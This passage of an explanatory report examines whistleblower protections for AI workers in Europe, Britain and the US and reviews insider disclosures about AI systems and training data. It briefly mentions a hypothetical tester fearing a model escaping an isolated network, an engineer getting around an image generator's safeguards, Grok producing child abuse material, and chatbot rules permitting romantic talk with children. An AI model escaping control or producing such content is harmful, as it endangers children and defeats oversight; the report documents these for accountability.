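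Article 5(b) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. This exception could help a worker whose report falls outside the Whistleblower Directive, because the wrongdoing need not break one of the EU laws listed in that directive. But it only defeats the trade secret claim, so an employer could still dismiss the worker unless another law forbade it.

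| | US immunity | Whistleblower Directive, Article 21(7) | Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker reveals | A suspected violation of any US law | A breach of EU law in a listed field | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
| Purpose | Solely to report or investigate the violation | Motive is irrelevant, but the disclosure must seem necessary | To protect the general public interest |
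| Recipients | US officials and lawyers, in confidence | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies | No fixed list |
| Public disclosure | No | Yes, if the conditions for going public are met | Possibly |
| Claim for breach of an NDA | Not mentioned | Blocked | Not mentioned |

The US immunity is better for a worker who wants legal advice before deciding whether to report, because it explicitly covers disclosures to lawyers. The Whistleblower Directive preserves the confidentiality of conversations with lawyers but does not list them as recipients of reports. A European worker who shows her lawyer a secret document probably runs little risk, but the Directive has no equally explicit protection for doing so.

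Unlike the US immunity, the European rules can still protect a worker who gives a trade secret to a newspaper after an authority has ignored her warning. This puts the company at greater risk, because her belief may be reasonable but wrong. Reports to officials are less risky for companies, because officials may use a trade secret only as far as they need to follow up the report.

### Three problems with training data

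Article 87 most clearly protects reports of false training-content summaries. Suppose a data engineer knows that her company left a large collection of pirated books out of the summary it must publish for a new general-purpose model. The duty to publish is in force, the AI Office can investigate, and the reporting tool is meant for people like her. If the company had instead released the model before August 2025, there may be no breach of the AI Act for her to report until August 2027.

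A worker who reports that a company used personal data without a legal basis also has a strong case for protection. Such use breaches the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the Whistleblower Directive has covered data protection from the start. The company may reply that it had a "legitimate interest" in scraping public pages, which the GDPR accepts in some circumstances, but the worker needs only reasonable grounds to think the company is wrong.

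Reports of undocumented bias in a high-risk system currently have the weakest protection. The AI Act will require developers of these systems to examine their training data for bias and document what they did, but for hiring systems the duty begins only in December 2027. It will cover a privately used system already on the market by then only if the developer significantly changes the system's design. A company could therefore avoid the duty by releasing a biased model in November 2027 and leaving it largely unchanged. Most companies do update their models, but a worker might then have to argue that retraining counts as a significant change.

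Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This removed an excuse companies sometimes give for not testing for bias, that privacy law prevents them from collecting the sensitive information they would need, such as ethnicity. The résumé firm had little excuse even before the amendments, because the GDPR does not class a person's sex as specially protected data.

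### The British alternative

The United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to adopt the Directive, and it relies instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers fewer kinds of worker but more kinds of wrongdoing. British workers can report a crime, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or a failure to comply with any legal obligation, if they reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. They can report a danger without identifying a law, EU or otherwise, that forbids it.

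Courts have treated contracts as a source of legal obligations, so the engineer could argue that her firm's breach of a website's terms counts as a breach of a legal obligation, if she reasonably thinks reporting it serves the public. The British act covers disclosures to legal advisers and, under strict conditions, can protect disclosures to the press. It makes workers' cases harder to prove, because an employee who claims unfair dismissal wins only if her report was the main reason for the dismissal.

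### Gaps between countries and beyond the Union

Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI workers, report that every member state had adopted a law to implement it by July 2025. But the Commission found in 2024 that several of these laws fell short, including in which breaches they cover and how they protect workers from retaliation. Before Article 87 took effect, Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their national laws. A worker should therefore check her own country's law before relying on the Directive's wording.

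The authorities may not be ready either. 高 reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of a contact point for enforcing the AI Act by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not named a regulator to receive disclosures about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

The AI Office does not pay for information, and the Directive does not require anyone to. Workers can get free advice and sometimes legal aid, and member states may offer financial or psychological support. In Belgium, a public human rights institute can help with legal costs. Such support is useful to someone facing a lawsuit, but it would not replace millions of euros in lost equity.

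The tester who expects a model to escape might have less protection in Europe than in New York. She has to connect the danger to a breach of EU law. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions, so if her company tests an unreleased model on a network it believes is isolated, there may be no breach to report. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about models that a company uses only internally. She would have a better case if the company had already released the model and neglected its cybersecurity, because the Act requires developers to secure the riskiest general-purpose models.

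National law may fill this gap. France protects people who report a threat to the general interest, and Ireland protects workers who report a danger to health or safety. Both laws could cover the tester even if her company has followed the AI Act, though in Ireland she might have to show that a computer attack could injure someone.

The most serious limit for AI is geographical, because most leading developers are American. AIWI explains that an engineer in California can use the AI Office's tool, but European protection against retaliation depends on a contract under EU law. She probably also lacks US trade secret immunity for such a report. AIWI suggests that she might gain protection by also reporting to the SEC if the company misled its shareholders. Otherwise she should keep trade secrets out of a report to Brussels and rely on anonymity.

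### The engineer's case in Europe

If the engineer's firm were in the EU, the scraping would be her strongest finding instead of her weakest. The firm copied thousands of people's names, addresses and job histories, which are personal data, so she would have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the GDPR even if ignoring the website's terms was only a breach of contract.

The bias test is a harder case because the AI Act's rules for hiring systems do not yet apply and the Directive does not list discrimination. But the GDPR requires companies to use personal data fairly and restricts important decisions that are fully automated, and the firm's model rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the firm could not easily put all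 the responsibility on its customers. The engineer could reasonably report the pass rates as evidence of a data protection problem.

The firm's false claim to customers that the data were licensed would probably not qualify by itself, because those customers are businesses and the consumer laws the Directive covers mainly protect individuals. She could still mention it, since it suggests that the firm tried to conceal how it got the data. Some national laws would cover the claim directly.

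She should send her report to the national data protection authority. The AI Office is probably the wrong place, because her firm sells a specialised model rather than a general-purpose one. She could also tell her employer, but the Directive does not require her to, and she might decide against it if she expects the firm to delete the scraping logs.

Suppose the authority does nothing for three months, or six if the case justifies it, and the employee then goes to a newspaper. She would probably be protected if she gave the reporter the pass rates and the name of the scraped website. She would not be protected for handing over the firm's new method of measuring bias, because readers can understand the breach without it. If the firm fired her the next day, it would have to prove that it had a justified reason.

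## How hidden facts about AI systems and training data have come out

Few whistleblower laws would protect the engineer if she took her findings to a newspaper, yet most insiders whose disclosures about AI have become public went to the press. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes sixteen anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, all of which came out through journalists. The disclosures cover subjects from shortened safety tests to a stalled data centre project, but none is mainly about where a company got its training data. The best-documented disclosures about data go back to 2018.

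### Facebook profiles and Amazon's hiring model

Christopher Wylie had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used personal data to aim advertisements at voters. In March 2018 he told British and American newspapers how the company had obtained data from roughly 50 million Facebook profiles. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had collected the data through a personality quiz that also took information about respondents' friends. Wylie supported his account with emails, invoices and contracts.

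The Guardian had reported in 2015 that the firm was using Facebook data for a presidential campaign, but the story had little effect beyond Facebook asking for the data to be deleted. Wylie could show how many people were affected, and he could explain the purpose because, as Katyal notes, he claimed to have come up with the idea himself.

No US law clearly protected him, and Katyal counts him among the first technology whistleblowers to risk a lawsuit for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. He had left the firm in 2014, so it could not dismiss him. His disclosures led to federal inquiries, and Cambridge Analytica closed within two months. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty. The FTC also ordered Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it.

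The closest known match to the engineer's bias test comes from Amazon. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people, that the company had spent years on a model for rating job applicants. The model had learned from a decade of résumés, mostly from men, and it marked down those containing the word "women's". Amazon had abandoned the project by early 2017 and said its recruiters never used it to evaluate applicants, so the disclosure didn't change the system. But the public learned why the model had gone wrong, which no rejected applicant could have worked out. Title VII can protect people who complain to the press about hiring discrimination, although the five sources might have struggled to show that describing an abandoned experiment counted as opposing an unlawful practice.

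### Shane Jones's reports to Microsoft and the government

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried official channels before going public. In December 2023, while testing OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 on his own initiative, he found a way around some of its safeguards. Microsoft told him to report this to OpenAI. He did, and then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded that he delete the post, and he deleted it.

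In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general, and he later met Senate committee staff. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC and to a committee of Microsoft's board. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, which contains these letters, Jones (2024) complained about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool built on DALL·E 3. When a user asked only for a "car accident", it sometimes added a sexualised woman to the picture. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool, or at least to warn users and stop rating its app as suitable for everyone.

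Jones gave the board more than 200 sample images. Anyone with access to the product could have made them, so they raised no obvious trade secret problem. OpenAI had also published a warning in October 2023 about sexualised images of women. But outsiders could not have known how Microsoft handled complaints. Emails to the address for concerns about responsible AI went to five people, and senders received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told Jones that reports sent there never reached the leader's team.

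Jones had little legal protection. The FTC Act does not forbid retaliation, and a misleading age rating is very different from the frauds that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers. Microsoft did not dismiss him, and according to AIWI's *Shane Jones* he still works there.

*Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further. AIWI found no public sign that the FTC did anything more. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts within days, though Stuff (2024), a technology site, noted that people could still generate questionable images. CNBC had by then reproduced some of Jones's results, so publicity may have prompted this change more than his letter to the regulator did. Both companies said they had investigated his original report and found no fault in their safeguards.

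### Suchir Balaji's argument about copyright

Suchir Balaji helped develop the models behind ChatGPT for about four years and left OpenAI in August 2024. In October he told the New York Times that the company was breaking copyright law. He died the following month, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025, *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide*).

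Balaji's evidence was unusual because it was mostly an argument. In *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, Balaji (2024) used public studies and his own tests of ChatGPT, and noted that its training data "is not publicly known". He went through the four factors US courts weigh when deciding whether someone may copy a work without permission, and used information theory to try to estimate one of them, how much of the original the copier took.

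He measured how predictable ChatGPT's answers were. He assumed that ordinary English carries about 0.95 bits of new information per character, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model's answer is so predictable that each character carries only 0.19 bits, he attributes the missing 0.76 bits, or 80%, to the training data. For his sample answers, this share ranged from 73% to 94%.

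Balaji acknowledged that these figures could be too high, because the last stage of ChatGPT's training makes its answers more predictable anyway. A larger problem is that the figures compare an answer with the training data as a whole, while a copyright case usually concerns particular works. An answer can also be highly predictable without drawing on anyone's creative choices, as the answer to a simple sum is.

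*Former OpenAI Staffer Claims AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (Hershberger, 2024) reports that Balaji also said in his interview that OpenAI had treated early versions of its technology as research projects, so employees felt free to train them on any data without worrying about permission. Section 1102.5 would not have protected this disclosure to the press. OpenAI is not known to have changed its data in response. But in November 2024, lawyers for the newspaper, which was suing OpenAI, named him among the people who might hold relevant documents, according to *Suchir Balaji*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article.

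### Leaked messages about video scraping at Nvidia

In August 2024 the news site 404 Media published *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, based on internal emails, documents and Slack messages. Nvidia, best known for its AI chips, was collecting videos from YouTube and other sources for a model it called Cosmos. Some employees asked whether they could legally use the videos, or datasets that academics had compiled for research. Managers told them that the highest levels of the company had approved it.

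The leak also showed that staff had downloaded the videos through a rotating set of internet addresses, a detail that Willison (2024), a software developer, highlighted. This can make it harder for a website to notice and block mass copying, so it could matter in a dispute over whether Nvidia got around YouTube's defences. Nvidia told 404 Media that it complied fully with "the letter and the spirit of copyright law".

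If the employees who questioned their managers worked in California and reasonably suspected a violation, section 1102.5 probably protected those questions. It did not protect anyone who passed the messages to a reporter. Neither the source of the documents nor any action by Nvidia against that person has become public.

A YouTube creator, David Millette, sued Nvidia that month but dropped the case the following March, Law360 reported in *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping*. In November 2025 the owners of three YouTube channels also sued, citing the leaked messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). Plaintiffs normally cannot demand a company's internal messages until a judge has let their case go ahead, so the leak gave the channel owners evidence when they would otherwise have had to guess.

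Evidence of scraping may still not be enough to win a DMCA claim. MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026) reports Nvidia's reply that anyone with an internet connection could watch the videos, so YouTube's measures did not control access to them. In November 2026 a New York judge let a similar suit against Runway AI proceed, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

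### How companies shape a chatbot's answers

Chatbots are built with scraped material, but people also rate a chatbot's answers and write rules for what it may say. Several leaks have come from this rating and rule-writing.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of about 200 pages, which AIWI says came from an anonymous employee. The document's rules allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and to make racist arguments in some hypothetical discussions. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed. The document showed that lawyers and engineers had approved such chatbot answers in advance. If outsiders had only coaxed a bad answer from a chatbot, Meta might have dismissed it as a malfunction.

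A month later, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who labelled data for the chatbot Grok told Business Insider that they had come across users' requests for sexual images of children. Some said Grok had produced such material. AIWI notes that xAI filed no reports of such material in 2024 with the national centre that collects them, while other companies filed about 67,000 concerning AI. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it, so a California worker who took the problem to a manager or the police could have relied on section 1102.5. The number of workers made the story much more convincing than one labeller's account would have been.

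AIWI credits the workers with triggering criminal investigations in France and Malaysia. This probably overstates their role, because Grok users caused an international scandal in December 2025 by making sexualised fake pictures of real people. AIWI also lists a French police raid that came days after another story about xAI, though police seldom prepare a raid that quickly.

The most detailed recent disclosure about labelling concerns ChatGPT. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations. For each request, a contractor summarises what the user wants and then rates several possible answers. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels and real requests. Usernames were missing, but contractors sometimes saw a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which could include where the person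 lived.

OpenAI said it used software to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that some could get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. Nobody could have discovered these reviewers by testing ChatGPT. Whether the practice breaks any law depends partly on what OpenAI told its users, so a contractor would have had trouble knowing whether a report to an agency was protected. The leak further reduced users' privacy by showing real conversations to a journalist. Cox did not quote any of them, to protect his sources.

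Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. Some of the human judgement that OpenAI was paying for had therefore come from AI. Contractors are well placed to notice this, but those who did it would have to admit their own misconduct to report it.

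### Pirated books and the power of discovery

The largest revelations about training data have come from lawsuits. In discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath.

Authors who sued Anthropic learned that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Under the $1.5 billion settlement that followed, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

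In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), discovery revealed that Meta's own staff had doubts about torrenting, a file-sharing method that pirates often use. One engineer had written that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on fair use, largely because the plaintiffs had not produced good evidence of harm to the market for their books.

Three authors sued Nvidia over books in March 2024, in a separate case that can be compared directly with the leak about videos. Ahrens, in *Nvidia*, describes court documents in which a member of Nvidia's data strategy team contacted Anna's Archive, a site that offers pirated books, about fast access to some 500 terabytes of files. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent*, Nvidia handed over further internal documents between April and July 2026. The plaintiffs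 now allege that Nvidia's software also uploaded pirated books to others, and that the company shared 250 million pages with Adobe. Nvidia argues that training on books is fair use.

The authors waited more than two years for those documents. The leaked messages about videos became public within months of some of the events they described. But the authors can ask a court to order the disclosure of more documents, while a journalist depends on the source to send them.

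Discovery has limits too. The two sides had agreed not to extend it past 1 July 2024. PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyers later revealed another download after that date, but argued that it did not justify reopening the search. Companies can also ask to black out sensitive passages. Until November 2026, the public version of the authors' complaint hid the names of the tools and partners involved.

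### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to online images, with captions, that developers have used to train several image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported from an outside audit that the list included links to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, which its creators apparently did not know about. Outside experts had confirmed about 1,000 of them.

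Thiel's team did not have to look at the images to find abuse material. They started with links that LAION's own software had rated as likely to be unsafe, compared digital fingerprints of the linked images with databases of known abuse material, and sent likely matches to child protection specialists. This method misses images that no database contains, so the true number was probably higher.

LAION, the German nonprofit that made the dataset, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. This did not change models already trained on the old version.

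Thiel could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he could not have done the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's data. A company that publishes its dataset therefore makes the data's faults easy to find, while a secretive competitor with worse data may escape criticism.

### What each route could find

Insiders revealed what companies had told their own staff: Meta's rules for its chatbots, the assurances Nvidia managers gave, and the instructions for people who read ChatGPT conversations. They could do this while the work was still going on, but their evidence was often incomplete because they could share only what they had seen or kept.

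Legal discovery uncovered messages from employees who would never have contacted a journalist. But it requires someone with a legal claim and the money to pursue it. Authors whose works ended up in pirated libraries could show that they had lost control of something valuable, but job applicants rejected by a biased résumé model rarely know that they have a claim. *Mobley v. Workday* could become an exception if the applicants' lawyers obtain evidence about how the software treats different groups.

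The LAION audit found a problem that no insider could have leaked, because nobody had counted the images. But a data audit seldom reveals what managers knew or why they chose a source.

At the résumé firm, a large customer could audit the pass rates for its own applicants, and the owner of the scraped site could sue to obtain the scraping logs, but neither would necessarily learn about the other problem. The engineer could report both problems and the firm's false claim to customers at once, and give investigators a reason to demand the rest of the evidence.

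### The pattern in eight insider cases

The table leaves out the dismissals and resignations over AI safety at OpenAI and Anthropic because most did not reveal a specific fact about a system or its data.

| Case | Main recipient | Evidence | Legal protection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wylie, 2018 | Press | Emails, invoices, contracts | None clear | Inquiries, a $5 billion penalty, an order to delete data |
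| Amazon's hiring model, 2018 | Press | Accounts from five people | Doubtful, under Title VII | No change; Amazon had already dropped the model |
| Jones, 2024 | Employer, Congress, state attorney general, FTC | Images from a public product | Little, if any | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Balaji, 2024 | Press and his own website | Public studies, tests of ChatGPT | None clear | No known change |
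| Nvidia's videos, 2024 | Press | Slack messages, emails, documents | None for the leak | Lawsuits |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Press | Internal document | None clear | Meta revised the rules |
| xAI's labellers, 2025 | Press | Accounts from more than 30 workers | None clear for talking to the press | More scrutiny from officials |
| ChatGPT reviewers, 2026 | Press | Guides, Slack channels, user requests | None clear | No known change |

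In seven of the eight cases, insiders relied mainly on the press. The exception is Jones, who wrote to the FTC but also spoke to reporters. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect his letter, because it reported possible deception about an AI product, but the act would not protect the seven disclosures to the press.

AI companies often claim secrecy, but none is publicly known to have sued any of these insiders over a trade secret. Several of the sources were anonymous, and a company that sues over a leaked document has to admit that the document is real. Companies seem much more willing to sue when a worker joins a competitor. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* describes one such case. Companies also invoke trade secrecy to resist disclosure laws and to ask courts to redact documents.

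Three of the eight disclosures (Wylie's, Jones's and the one about Meta's chatbots) led to a known change in a product, its rules or its data. AIWI, by contrast, reports that all six of the named whistleblower cases in its collection affected the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect and chose the six from more than 70 cases. Only two of the six significantly influenced new laws.

### Cases that leave no public trace

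These counts cover only disclosures that became public, which may be a small and unusual share of the total. Suppose ten engineers at different firms find biased models. Six tell their managers, and three of those firms quietly fix the problem. Two engineers file confidential reports with an agency, one says nothing, and one goes to a newspaper. The public would see only the newspaper case, so it would look as though every insider goes to the press.

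Agencies add to this effect when they properly protect confidentiality. The SEC protects its whistleblowers' identities, and a state attorney general may settle with a company without revealing that an employee's report started the investigation. The thirty famous cases that Beri and Baker studied also leave out such reports.

Internal inquiries occasionally become public. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers at the coding start-up Cursor found a potential problem while SpaceX was buying the company. Without a press report, outsiders would probably never have known about the inquiry.

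Successful suppression is even harder to detect. OpenAI's secret exit agreements became widely known only after people such as Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. AIWI also describes a February 2026 press report that OpenAI's security staff had built a special version of ChatGPT to help find leakers. They gave it a news article, and it searched internal messages and documents for people who had access to the same information. Staff who hear about such a tool may decide not to speak to a reporter, and nobody outside the company can count how many stay silent.

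Trade secrecy may therefore deter many more people than one would guess from the absence of lawsuits. A lawyer's letter can stop someone who cannot afford a defence, and a settlement may forbid both sides to mention it. The engineer's case would not appear in any table if the résumé firm sent her such a letter and she dropped the matter, or if her manager read the bias test, withdrew the model and thanked her.
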